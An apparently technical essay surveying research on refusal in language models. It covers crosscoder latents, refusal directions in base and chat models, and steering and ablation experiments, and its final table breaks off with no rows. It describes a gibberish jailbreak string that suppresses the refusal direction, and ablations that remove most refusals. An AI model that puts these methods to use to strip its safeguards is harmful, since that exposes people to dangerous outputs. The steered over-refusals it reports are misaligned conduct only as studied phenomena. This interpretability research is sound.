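Researchers cannot tell from a crosscoder whether a refusal latent is new or only has a new trigger. But they can get some idea of what the latent represents from the inputs that activate it, and they can look for the chat model's refusal direction in the base model's activations without using a dictionary. Both methods record activations without changing the model's computation.

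### Five refusal latents in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues describe five refusal-related latents among the 134 chat-only latents of their BatchTopK crosscoder. Latent 70149 (numbers are positions in the dictionary) activates on requests for harmful instructions, 7736 on sensitive content in general, 24613 on harmful content, and 20384 on stereotypes. Latent 38009 activates after the model has refused.

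To label a latent, they collected text that activated it at five levels of strength, from barely active to nearly its maximum, and guessed what the samples had in common. They then wrote prompts of their own to test the guess. Four of these were "How to build a bomb?", "Why are men so evil?", "I really don't like french people" and "Should sex hurt?". The results are clearest for three of the latents:

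| Latent | Responds to | Highest strength on the test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 on the bomb question, 0 on the other three |
| 20384 | Stereotypes | 47.9 on the remark about French people, 0 on the bomb question |
| 7736 | Sensitive content in general | Between 43.6 and 64.9 on at least three of the four |

Of the bomb question and the remark about French people, latent 70149 is active only on one and latent 20384 only on the other, so neither is a general detector of content the model should avoid. Latent 7736 comes closer to being one.

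The zeros in the table are more informative than the sizes of the other numbers. Doubling a latent's decoder vectors and halving its activation strengths would leave every reconstruction unchanged, so values of 75.8 for one latent and 47.9 for another don't mean the first responded more strongly.

There are also only four test prompts, and only the bomb question asks how to do something, so these prompts alone can't show whether 70149 responds to harmful instructions or to instructions of any kind. If it responded to all instructions, the collected samples should have revealed that, but the labels still depend on human judgement and are easy to mix up. A summary table in the paper appears to have swapped the descriptions of 24613 and 20384, since the test prompts and the steering examples both connect 20384 with stereotypes.

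An automated check gives some support to labels of this kind. Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write an explanation of each latent from examples that activated it, then scored how well the explanation distinguished new activating examples from similar text that didn't activate the latent. They tested the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms in each crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the explanations scored about equally well regardless of how chat-specific the latents were. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling scored much worse, so the false chat-only latents were also harder to describe.

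### How much of these latents the base model has

The five latents have relative decoder norms between 0.902 and 0.936, close to the 0.9 cut-off. Their base vectors are therefore about 13% to 20% as long as their chat vectors. Minder and colleagues list the latents as chat-specific, but they allow a reconstruction ratio of up to 0.5, so the base model's rebuilt activations could contain up to half as much of a latent's chat vector as the chat model's do.

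A related latent from the L1 crosscoder shows why the ratios are needed alongside the norms. Latent 51408 responds to sensitive topics that call for a balanced answer. It reached 44.7 on a question about Taiwan, 40.1 on one asking why apartheid was good for South Africa and 29.2 on one about war, but 0 on a question about flowers. Its relative decoder norm is 0.964, so its base vector is only 7% as long as its chat vector, a smaller fraction than for any of the five. By that measure it looks newer than the BatchTopK refusal latents, but its reconstruction ratio is 0.59, so the base model contains a good deal of it. This is to be expected, since plenty of ordinary writing about apartheid or Taiwan is careful in tone.

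The norms are more trustworthy in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where they correlate strongly with both ratios (0.73 for reconstruction and 0.87 for error). Even when the ratios are low, the base model could still use the same vectors on other tokens.

Chat models also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to harm, and the same crosscoder has latents for some of these. Latent 6583 responds when a question needs information that the model doesn't have. It reached 46.4 on "How did the Giants play in the MLB yesterday?" and 52.4 on a question about the current price of gold, but 0 on "Who are the Giants?" and on a question about what determines the gold price. Its relative decoder norm is 0.945 and its reconstruction ratio is 0.25. Latent 2138 responds to questions about personal experiences and feelings, especially those about Gemma itself. It reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only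 15.7 on "When are people scared?".

These pairs are better evidence than the refusal prompts because the two questions in each pair share most of their words and differ mainly in whether a chat model can simply answer. They also suggest that harmful requests are only some of the situations in which chat tuning taught Gemma not to give a plain answer. A refusal direction computed from harmful and harmless requests would not necessarily capture the other situations.

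### Detecting harm, preparing to refuse and registering a refusal

A latent that responds to harmful requests could be detecting harm or helping to produce a refusal. A latent that is active around a refusal could also be responding to one that has already happened.

Latent 38009 becomes active only after the model has refused, so it can't have caused that refusal. An activation at one token can influence later layers at that token and everything at later tokens, but nothing at earlier tokens. The latent could still affect what comes next, such as whether the model suggests an alternative or gives way when the user asks again.

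For the other four latents, token position is less decisive. A latent that is active on the word "bomb" is more likely to represent the topic than a decision, because the model hasn't yet processed the rest of the request. A latent that is active on the template tokens after the request could represent the request's harmfulness or help prepare the answer. Minder and colleagues found that most chat-only latents with low ratios, the ones most specific to the chat model, are active mainly on template tokens. The share of activations on these tokens ranges from 25% for a latent that responds to missing information to 93% for one that responds to requests for detail.

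The better way to separate harm from refusal is to find prompts where only one of them is present. "I really don't like french people" contains no request to refuse, although the model may well object to the sentiment. "Should sex hurt?" is a health question that a good assistant should answer. Latent 7736 was active on at least two of the three prompts that didn't ask for harmful instructions, which fits a detector of sensitive content better than a signal that the model is about to refuse. The response of latent 20384 to the remark about French people also fits a detector of sensitive content better.

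Jailbreaks are the opposite case, a harmful request without a refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues generated 100 strings of 20 tokens, each optimised to make Qwen 1.8B comply with a particular harmful request. One of these strings, mostly gibberish, worked on a wide range of requests. They measured the cosine similarity between activations and the refusal direction across 128 prompts, and found that the string suppressed the spread of the direction from the request to later tokens.

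With the string added, the requests were as harmful as before, but the model no longer refused and the refusal direction was weaker. This suggests that the direction tracks whether the model will refuse more closely than it tracks the content of the request. But the string may have stopped the model from recognising the harm, which would also have weakened a direction that represented only harm. The result comes from one string and one small model, because the researchers had difficulty finding strings that worked across prompts and models.

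### A copyright-refusal latent in GPT-OSS-20B

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They found a latent exclusive to GPT-OSS-20B that relates to a different kind of refusal, the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering along it switches this behaviour on or off.

The two models have different architectures and split text into different tokens, so the researchers first matched stretches of text that covered the same content. They then trained on 100 million matched pairs of middle-layer activations, half from web text and half from chat transcripts, with 200 latents active for each pair.

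Their dictionary, the *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder*, has three separate parts: latents for model A only, latents for model B only, and shared latents. The reconstruction of A uses the first part and the shared part, and the reconstruction of B uses the second part and the shared part:

$$\hat{h}^{A} = \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^{A}, \qquad \hat{h}^{B} = \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^{B}$$

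Here $I_A$ and $I_B$ are the latents reserved for each model, $I_S$ are the shared latents, and constants are omitted. A latent in $I_A$ also activates only in response to A's activations. It isn't used to reconstruct B's activations, so errors in that reconstruction never adjust it during training, and nothing pushes it to become useful to both models.

They compared this design with two others on artificial activations that contained 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model. All three designs learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, but the delay was smaller with reserved latents. The extra false positives were either shared concepts that the crosscoder had put in a reserved part or latents that matched no concept. Latents that match no concept may be easy to spot in practice because they tend to be hard to interpret.

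The copyright latent corresponds to a measurable difference between the two models' behaviour, which supports its exclusivity. Its zero vector for DeepSeek's model is not evidence of exclusivity, because in this design the researchers fixed that vector at zero before training.

The researchers also devised a test of whether a latent is exclusive to one model that doesn't depend on the crosscoder, and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's vector. They then steered one model with the original vector and the other with the translated one, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were. Latents from the reserved parts more often had effects that didn't carry over to the other model, while many of the supposedly exclusive latents from an ordinary crosscoder had nearly the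 same effect in both.

In that comparison, the ordinary crosscoder's 500 latents most tilted towards Llama had an average score corresponding to a Qwen vector about 13% as long as the Llama one. For the 500 most tilted towards Qwen, the Llama vector was about 20% as long as the Qwen one. The base vectors of Gemma's refusal latents fall in the same range, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that an ordinary crosscoder almost never produces a vector of exactly zero. A base vector of that length is therefore weak evidence that Gemma's base model has a faint version of the same concept.

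Both models in the GPT-OSS comparison were already tuned, so the copyright latent can't show what chat tuning adds to a base model. It does show that refusal can have subject-specific parts. If both models refuse to help with weapons, a latent for that would belong in the shared part, and the reserved parts would mostly contain latents for subjects on which the models' policies differ. A list of exclusive refusal latents may therefore depend as much on which models are compared as on how refusal works in either of them.

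### Reading the chat model's direction in base models

Arditi and colleagues examined the base model more directly. In an appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through four chat models and their base models. They computed the cosine similarity between the activations at every layer and each chat model's refusal direction. They did not compute a new direction for the base model.

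The researchers added a newline to the end of each instruction and recorded activations only at that token. The chat models also received the part of the template that comes before an instruction, while the base models received nothing before it. This format avoids the closing template tokens, which the base models might not have handled well. However, it also means that the researchers often measured activations at a different token from the one that had supplied the direction. For Llama 3 8B, for instance, the direction came from layer 12 of 32, at the marker that ends the user's turn.

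In all four pairs, the base model's activations, much like the chat model's, had high cosine similarity with the direction on harmful instructions and low similarity on harmless ones. This is a fairly demanding test, since the direction came from another model and often from another token. Arditi and colleagues conclude from this result that fine-tuning repurposes the direction.

This result is hard to reconcile with the jailbreak experiment, in which the Qwen 1.8B chat model didn't refuse harmful requests and the direction was weak. According to Arditi and colleagues, base models don't refuse harmful requests either, yet the direction was strong in them. If the direction represented only "about to refuse", it should have been weak in the base models, and if it represented only "harmful", it should have stayed strong in the jailbroken chat model, unless the jailbreak string also disguised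 the harm. A blend of the two would fit both results. The base models may also have been closer to refusing than Arditi and colleagues assumed, as *base llms refuse too* argues.

Differences in how the prompts are written may explain at least part of the effect. The harmful instructions came from collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. These collections differ in vocabulary and style as well as in harmfulness, and the direction may partly encode those differences. A base model represents vocabulary and style very well, so its activations would differ along the chat direction even if the two models shared only a representation of how AdvBench prompts are written. Testing harmless requests that contain dangerous words, such as how to kill a process on a computer, would help to rule this out.

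### Computing a separate direction for each model

Du and colleagues tested whether the base model's own refusal direction points the same way as the chat model's. They computed a direction separately in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B (base, Instruct, and one with supervised fine-tuning only), using 128 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. The base direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two.

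The supervised model had learned from example conversations but had not gone through the later stages that train a model on preferences between answers, so a difference in direction can appear after only the first stage of tuning. However, this model is Tulu 3, which another group trained from the same base as Llama's own Instruct model, so it isn't an earlier version of Instruct.

Tuning rotates some directions less than this. Du and colleagues also computed a truthfulness direction from true and false statements, and it was very similar in all three models. They trained a classifier on the base model's direction and used it to sort true from false statements by the Instruct model's activations. On six datasets, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points below to 3.8 points above that of a classifier trained on the Instruct model itself.

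Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat vectors of each shared latent. Their cosine similarity was above 0.9 for 90% of shared latents in the L1 crosscoder and 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Most concepts that both models use thus seem to keep roughly the same direction, which makes a very low cosine for refusal unusual.

Some of the contrast could come from the method. For truthfulness, each prompt opened with four worked examples, so the base and chat models were clearly doing the same task, and the researchers fixed the layer and token in advance. For refusal, they computed candidate directions at every layer and token and kept the most effective one. The best candidates in the two models may therefore come from different layers or tokens, which can make them differ for reasons unrelated to tuning. A base model that seldom refuses also gives a weak signal for choosing the best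 candidate. Comparing the two directions at each layer, with the token fixed, would show how much of the difference remains.

### How both results can hold

The two results sound contradictory, but a base model can separate harmful from harmless prompts along the chat direction even if its own direction is quite different. Suppose activations have two entries and harmless prompts average (0, 0) in both models. Harmful prompts average (4, 1) in the base model and (1, 4) in the chat model. These averages are then also the two refusal directions, and their cosine similarity is

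$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 1 \times 4}{\sqrt{17} \times \sqrt{17}} = \frac{8}{17} \approx 0.47$$

Scaled to length 1, the chat direction is (0.24, 0.97). The base model's average activation for harmful prompts is (4, 1), which has a projection of 1.94 on that direction. Harmless prompts have an average projection of 0. If individual projections are within 0.5 of their average, the harmful ones lie between 1.44 and 2.44 and the harmless ones between −0.5 and 0.5. The chat direction then separates the base model's harmful and harmless prompts perfectly, although it points far from the base model's own direction.

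In general, if $\delta$ is the base model's mean difference and $\theta$ the angle between the two directions, then the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the chat direction is

$$\text{gap} = \|\delta\| \cos\theta$$

In the example, the base model's difference has length 4.12 and its cosine with the chat direction is 0.47, so its component along that direction is 4.12 × 0.47 = 1.94. Whether that is enough to separate the prompts depends on how much individual prompts vary along the same direction.

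The reconciliation becomes harder as the cosine gets smaller. At a cosine of 0.1, the gap in the example would be only 0.41, and the two groups would overlap if the variation stayed the same. But real activations have far more entries than the example, and the variation along any single direction can be small compared with the distance between the averages. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 would look very low on a chart, but it would be about six times as large as expected by chance.

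The example is also consistent with the crosscoder's results. Suppose a latent has the chat vector (0, 1) and is equally active on all harmful prompts, and that the crosscoder reconstructs both models' activations exactly. The average for harmful prompts extends 1 unit along this vector in the base model and 4 units in the chat model, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.25, below the limit of 0.5 for a chat-specific latent. In this pair of models, Arditi and colleagues would find a clear separation in the base model, Du and colleagues would find two different directions, and Minder and colleagues would find a chat-specific refusal latent.

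If the first entry represents dangerous subject matter and the second something closer to declining, tuning in this example has shifted the emphasis from the first to the second. Real models may not work this way, and nobody has run all three measurements on the same pair of models. The Gemma models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* are one generation older than those Minder and colleagues studied, and Du and colleagues compared directions in detail for Llama 3.1. So the results are compatible, but the example doesn't establish that a single mechanism produces them all.

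### From a readable direction to one the model uses

The activation readings support the view that the base model already represents something along the direction. They can't show that the chat model's refusals depend on that same representation, which must also be true if tuning repurposed the direction.

A base model has to distinguish requests for weapons from requests for recipes just to predict text. That distinction would be readable along many directions, possibly including the chat model's refusal direction, even if no later layer used it. Chat tuning could then have built a separate path to refusal that happens to overlap with that direction.

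A low reading is also inconclusive. The base model might have the complete mechanism for refusing a request but fail to activate it because a bare instruction with a newline doesn't look like a conversation with an assistant. The direction would then be weak in the recorded activations, but adding it could still make the base model refuse.

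## What happens when refusal latents are added to a chat model

Adding a latent's vector to the chat model's activations tests whether the latent affects what the model writes, which activation readings alone can't show. For individual refusal latents in Gemma 2 2B, the published evidence consists of two answers to a question about cheese. Other experiments have tested many latents together, but they measured general chat behaviour or used latents from a different kind of dictionary.

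### Steering with one latent

Minder and colleagues steer with latent $j$ by changing the chat model's activation at every token $t$ of the prompt:

$$h_t^{\text{chat}} \leftarrow h_t^{\text{chat}} + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ is the latent's chat vector, $m_j$ is the latent's highest activation on held-out web and chat text, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. They steer at layer 13, where they trained the crosscoder. They steer the prompt, including its template tokens, but not the model's answer, because these latents are mostly active in the prompt.

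The prompt was "How do I make cheese?" With latent 70149 (harmful instructions) added at $\alpha = 1$, the model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home because the process is complex and requires specific knowledge, equipment and safety precautions. With latent 20384 (stereotypes) added at $\alpha = 5$, it warned that stereotypes about the topic are harmful and that generalizations about any group of people can be inaccurate. Both times, it then explained how to make cheese.

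Each objection resembles a response the model might give to the content that normally activates the latent, and has little to do with cheese. The model seems to have responded as if the prompt contained a dangerous request or a remark about some group of people. If so, the latents represent grounds for refusing, and later layers turn them into an objection.

Minder and colleagues suggest that the model eventually answers because it can repair itself despite the steered input. A simpler possible explanation is that steering at layer 13 affects only the later layers, so the earlier layers can still process an ordinary question about cheese as the model writes each new token. The refusal might have lasted longer if the researchers had also steered the tokens of the answer.

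One prompt shows that these vectors can change an answer in the expected way, but not how often they do so, and Minder and colleagues give no refusal rate over a set of harmless prompts. They also don't show what happens with a vector of the same size from a random latent, or from one unrelated to refusal, such as their latent for jokes. Without that comparison, the change might be partly due to the vector's size, since adding a large enough vector in almost any direction might disturb the model. The wording of the answers is some evidence of a more specific effect, because a random vector would be unlikely to produce a lecture on stereotypes.

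The steering strengths are another weakness. Even $\alpha = 1$ adds the latent's highest observed strength to every token of the prompt, whereas a latent might normally be that strong on only one or two tokens. Latent 20384 worked best at five times its highest strength, well outside the model's normal range. The researchers found both values by trial and error, so the two answers show the latents' effects at favourable settings. The test also only adds latents, so it can't show whether the model's refusals of harmful requests depend on them.

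### Patching chat latents into base activations

In a larger experiment, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat vectors of a set $S$ of latents, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result:

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If the latents in $S$ carry what the later layers need to behave like a chat model, adding them should bring the hybrid's predictions closer to the chat model's. The strengths $f_j(x)$ come from the crosscoder's encoder, which takes both models' activations as input. The experiment therefore tests whether the latents are useful at the right strengths, but not whether the base model could compute those strengths itself.

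The researchers measured the remaining difference with *KL divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token. If the hybrid gives token $v$ the probability $q(v)$ and the chat model gives it $p(v)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \ln \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. Suppose the chat model starts its answer with "I" with probability 0.8 and "Sure" with probability 0.2, while the hybrid without any added latents gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If adding latents changes the hybrid's probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence falls to about 0.03.

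The KL divergence fell by 87%, but the gap in probability shrank by only two thirds, from 0.3 to 0.1. For small gaps, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the divergence closes only about 30% of the gap. Percentage reductions in KL divergence therefore overstate how much of the gap a patch closes.

Minder and colleagues used 512 conversations, with requests from a general chat dataset and answers written by the chat model. The base and chat models differed most at the start of an answer, where average divergence over the first nine tokens measured was more than three times the average over whole answers.

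In the first experiment, replacing the crosscoder's entire reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and 78% over the first nine tokens. The BatchTopK and L1 crosscoders did almost equally well, so both capture about the same amount of the difference between the models.

Relative decoder norm picks out the latents responsible better in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the L1 crosscoder. The researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest norms in each and compared the top half with the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50%, and the bottom half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the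 top half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. This is good evidence that many of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents are artefacts, because it comes from the model's predictions rather than the dictionary's own measurements.

We can learn much less about refusal from the 50% reduction. The top half of the BatchTopK list contains 1,588 latents, including all 134 chat-only ones, and only five of those are the refusal latents. The others respond to things like requests for summaries, jokes and false statements by the user, and they could account for the whole reduction even if the refusal latents had no effect.

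The design also misses much of the decision to refuse. The hybrid only predicts each next token of an answer that the chat model has already written. If that answer begins "I cannot", the hybrid can predict much of the rest from those words. The researchers also left out the first token of every answer, where a refusal and a helpful answer often diverge, to allow a fair comparison with another test. Running the experiment on harmful requests, with the hybrid writing its own answers, would show whether the five refusal latents are enough to make it refuse.

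### Template tokens and reconstruction error

Minder and colleagues had to leave out the first token because of a test in which they used the chat model's full activation at template tokens and the base model's activation everywhere else. The divergence was 0.239 over whole answers and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, equal to or slightly better than with the top half of the latents. Much of what makes the chat model's predictions different is therefore available at the few tokens that mark the turns. They note that Leong and colleagues (2025) found that refusal also relies on information gathered at these tokens.

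Here too, part of the effect may occur only because the base model is unfamiliar with the template. Replacing the activations of an equal number of ordinary tokens would be a useful comparison.

The refusal latents also depend on template tokens to different degrees. These tokens account for 27% of the activations of latent 70149, 32% for 20384, 48% for 7736 (sensitive content) and 54% for 24613 (harmful content). The two latents in the cheese test activate mostly on other tokens. The researchers steered the whole prompt, so the test can't show whether the objections came from steering the words of the request or the template tokens.

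The crosscoder misses part of the chat model's behaviour. To measure how much, Minder and colleagues kept the base model's reconstruction but added the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of its activation that the crosscoder does not reconstruct. Over whole answers, this reduced the divergence slightly more than replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's had. The two reductions can add up to more than 100% because closing half of a small gap removes about three quarters of the divergence.

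Over the first nine tokens, the error did less than half as well as the reconstruction. The dictionary is therefore better at describing how an answer begins than how it continues. This is fairly encouraging for studying refusal, which usually appears early in the answer. But the error could still contain refusal structure, so the five latents may not be a complete list.

### Ten latents at a time

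*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports refusal rates and includes random controls, both of which the cheese test lacks. It covers 11 kinds of request, seven of which concern harmful or sensitive content, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four are requests that a model can't properly answer because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities it lacks, or treat it as a person.

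The latents come from sparse autoencoders trained on the chat model alone. For each kind of request, the researchers looked at the token just before the model's answer and scored every latent by how much more often it was active on one set of prompts than on the other:

$$s_j = P(j \text{ active} \mid \text{refused}) - P(j \text{ active} \mid \text{answered})$$

They averaged the decoder vectors of the ten highest-scoring latents and added a multiple of that average to the model's activations as it generated text. For comparison, they steered with the difference of means for the same kind of request.

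This selection favours latents that distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, whether or not the base model also has them. Minder and colleagues started from latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. A refusal latent that both models use equally could therefore be among the ten here but missing from the crosscoder's chat-only list.

The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model should refuse half of each. A separate classifier judged the answers. On responses where human annotators agreed with one another, the classifier matched them 96.3% of the time, while a search for stock phrases matched them 90.0% of the time. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B refused at the highest steering strengths tested.

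| Prompts used to find the direction | Difference of means: harmful / harmless refused | Ten latents: harmful / harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97% |
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% |
| Treating the model as a person | 100% / 97% | 94% / 95% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 89% / 81% |
| Requests beyond its abilities | 98% / 97% | 71% / 65% |

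Adding ten latents can produce nearly the same effect as adding the difference of means, although latents for requests beyond the model's abilities are less effective. Directions built from random latents caused much weaker changes, which did not grow steadily with steering strength, so the refusals were probably not just a reaction to a large disturbance.

The results in Llama were less clear. When steered with the ten latents for help with crimes, the model refused 98% of the harmless prompts but only 59% of the harmful ones. A vector that only made refusal more likely should not make a model refuse harmless requests more often than harmful ones. The model may have been breaking down at that steering strength, or the latents may have had other effects.

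Llama's baseline refusal rate on the test set is also uncertain. At a steering strength of zero, Llama refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones, instead of the intended 50% of each. Many of the harmless prompts chosen because Llama had refused them evidently don't cause refusal reliably. A modest change in refusals at a low steering strength could therefore be due to these unstable prompts. Gemma's near-total refusal is too large a change to explain this way.

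### Similar effects from different directions

The 11 differences of means don't all point the same way. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of them ranges from 0.92, for hate speech and help with crimes, to −0.06, for incomplete requests and harmless requests that look dangerous. When the researchers drew new prompts of the same kind, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain this variation.

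To compare the top refusal latents with the difference of means, the researchers multiplied each latent's vector by the latent's strength on a given prompt and added the results. For each kind of request, this sum had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the corresponding difference of means, so the latents account for most of each direction. However, the steering vector is a plain average that ignores the strengths, so this comparison doesn't show how closely the steering vector matches the difference of means.

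*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* attributes the similar effects to a core of latents that all 11 kinds of refusal share, along with a tail of more specialised ones. It reports that between 878 and 893 latents per layer are in the top 1,000 for every kind. This can't be right as stated, because the paper also reports that some pairs of kinds share as few as 731, and all 11 lists can't share more latents than any two of them do.

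An overlap of 731 would still be large, but each list has 1,000 latents, while steering used only ten. If only a few dozen latents distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, most of the latents on each list do not, and the overlap may have little to do with refusal. The overlap among the top ten would be more informative.

A latent's label also depends on which prompts are used to produce it. GPT-4 linked latent 550 to harmful public communications when given examples from all the datasets, but to requests in unsupported formats when given examples from only one. A latent that seems specific to one kind of refusal may therefore have a broader role.

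### Differences in the reasons for refusing

The steering directions differ most in the reasons the model gives for refusing. When the researchers asked the model how to steal money from an old lady, steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it say that it did not understand. The direction for requests beyond its abilities made it say that it was only a text-based AI without a body. Directions for harmful content made it object on moral grounds or, for professional advice, say that it was not a lawyer.

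To measure this, they steered each model on 25 harmful prompts per direction, all of which it had refused without steering, and had a language model classify the answers. The table gives the most common type of answer and its share.

| Steering direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | Inability (100%) | Safety or ethics (48%) | Safety or ethics (64%) |
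| Incomplete requests | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Requests beyond its abilities | Inability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Inability (84%) |
| Help with crimes | Safety or ethics (88%) | Safety or ethics (92%) | Safety or ethics (100%) |
| Hate speech | Safety or ethics (72%) | Safety or ethics (88%) | Safety or ethics (100%) |

The last two rows show little, since a chat model would probably refuse a harmful request on safety or ethical grounds anyway. The first three are more informative because steering replaced the obvious reason for refusing with one that didn't fit the request. The effect is very clear in Gemma and weaker in Llama. In Qwen, steering along the direction for incomplete requests made the model stop refusing most of these prompts, so that direction doesn't simply make the model refuse.

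This is the same pattern as in the cheese test, but across more prompts and three models. The steered model refuses for the reason that would fit the prompts used to derive the direction. Some of the differences therefore probably come from how the model interprets the request, so it is misleading to treat them as style alone.

### What ablation separates

Steering can make two mechanisms look like one, because activating either might produce a refusal. Ablation is a better test, since removing one mechanism should leave the refusals that depend on the other.

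The researchers collected 227 prompts that Gemma refused and ablated one direction at a time. The best of the 11 directions stopped only 14.1% of the refusals, and most stopped almost none. These results don't necessarily mean that refusal has many separate mechanisms, because another direction, computed from 32 selected harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts, stopped 75.8%. One of the 11 directions came from the same collection and stopped 1.8%.

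New samples of the same kind usually give nearly the same direction, so it is unclear why two directions from one collection differ so much. A direction's failure to stop other kinds of refusal is weak evidence that they have separate mechanisms, because a direction found with different prompts may stop them.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* argues that directions computed from a mixture of sources generalise better, which would support a shared core. The direction from one mixture, of short questions that the model clearly refused, stopped 78.9% of Gemma's refusals on average over five random draws. The direction from another, with three harmful prompts from each of the 11 kinds, averaged 45.8%. The single-source direction stopped 75.8%, so mixing sources seems to matter less than choosing the right prompts.

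The successful ablations are more useful for working out how many refusal mechanisms each model has. In Gemma, ablating the direction from the 32 selected prompts stopped 95.7% of refusals involving harmful or sensitive content but only 25.0% of refusals of requests that the model couldn't properly answer. In Qwen 7B, the figures were 92.4% and 75.7%. Gemma appears to have an at least partly separate mechanism for declining requests it can't answer, while Qwen's mechanisms for the two kinds of refusal overlap much more. These percentages measure only whether the model stopped refusing, so some of the answers may have been useless.

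### Models that reason before answering

In a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning can help maintain a refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it refused without steering. They computed a difference of means at the end of the prompt and subtracted it from the model's activations, which should make the model comply.

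Steering made the model comply with at most 39% of the requests when it kept its original reasoning and rewrote only the final answer. Compliance rose to 70% with the reasoning removed and to 94% when the model could write new reasoning under steering. With this new reasoning but no steering, the model still complied with 48% of the requests.

A direction can therefore control refusal in a reasoning model, but much of its effect comes from changing the reasoning that the model writes before answering. The 94% result is consistent with *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, which also found that ablation stopped most refusals. The low figure with fixed reasoning is unsurprising because the model had already written an argument for refusing and only had to continue from it.

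Yang and colleagues conclude that activations and written reasoning jointly encode refusal. A single refusal direction in the activations could explain this if it influences both the reasoning and the final answer, with the text preserving its earlier effect. They tested only one model and did not establish which parts of the reasoning caused it to refuse.

### Several triggers or several mechanisms?

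The evidence suggests that different kinds of harmful content trigger refusal through a largely shared mechanism. Gemma's crosscoder latents respond to different content, and the two tested on the cheese question produced objections that matched the content they respond to. In the larger models, directions from different kinds of harmful request all cause refusal. Ablating one well-chosen direction stops most refusals of harmful requests in Gemma and Qwen.

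The high refusal rates make the case for a shared mechanism look stronger than it is, because steering and ablation can't distinguish two mechanisms whose directions are similar. The case also doesn't extend to every kind of refusal, since after the ablation Gemma still refused many requests it can't answer.

Ablating the crosscoder latents one at a time would be a more direct test. If 70149 and 20384 trigger the same mechanism, removing 70149 should weaken a common refusal direction in later layers when someone asks how to build a bomb, but not when they make a remark about French people. Removing 20384 should do the reverse. If the latents belong to separate mechanisms, the refusals they cause should depend on different directions in the later layers too.

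## Base models that refuse, and steering them with the chat model's direction

Base models refuse some harmful requests without being tuned to. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues gave three base models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and the models refused 48% of them on average. The matching chat models refused 90%. Ablating the chat model's refusal direction removed nearly all of the base model's refusals in two of the three cases.

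This is the most direct evidence that chat tuning strengthens something the base model already had. But it comes from three small models. One behaved differently, and the pre-training data of the other two may have included ChatGPT's refusals.

### Refusal rates before tuning

The three base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The first two have official chat versions. For LLaMA 1, the researchers used Vicuna 7B, a chat model that an outside group made by fine-tuning LLaMA 1. They generated answers by always taking the model's most likely next token. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and also read answers themselves as a check.

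The base and chat models both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so something in the harmful requests made the base models much more likely to refuse.

Kissane and colleagues credit similar evidence to an earlier paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which gave base models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma 7B to 85.4%. The remaining answers could have been harmless because they were nonsense, but Kissane and colleagues learned by correspondence that both models did refuse.

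Qi and colleagues also wrote the first few words of the answer and let the base model continue. The table shows how often the whole answer was then harmful.

| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
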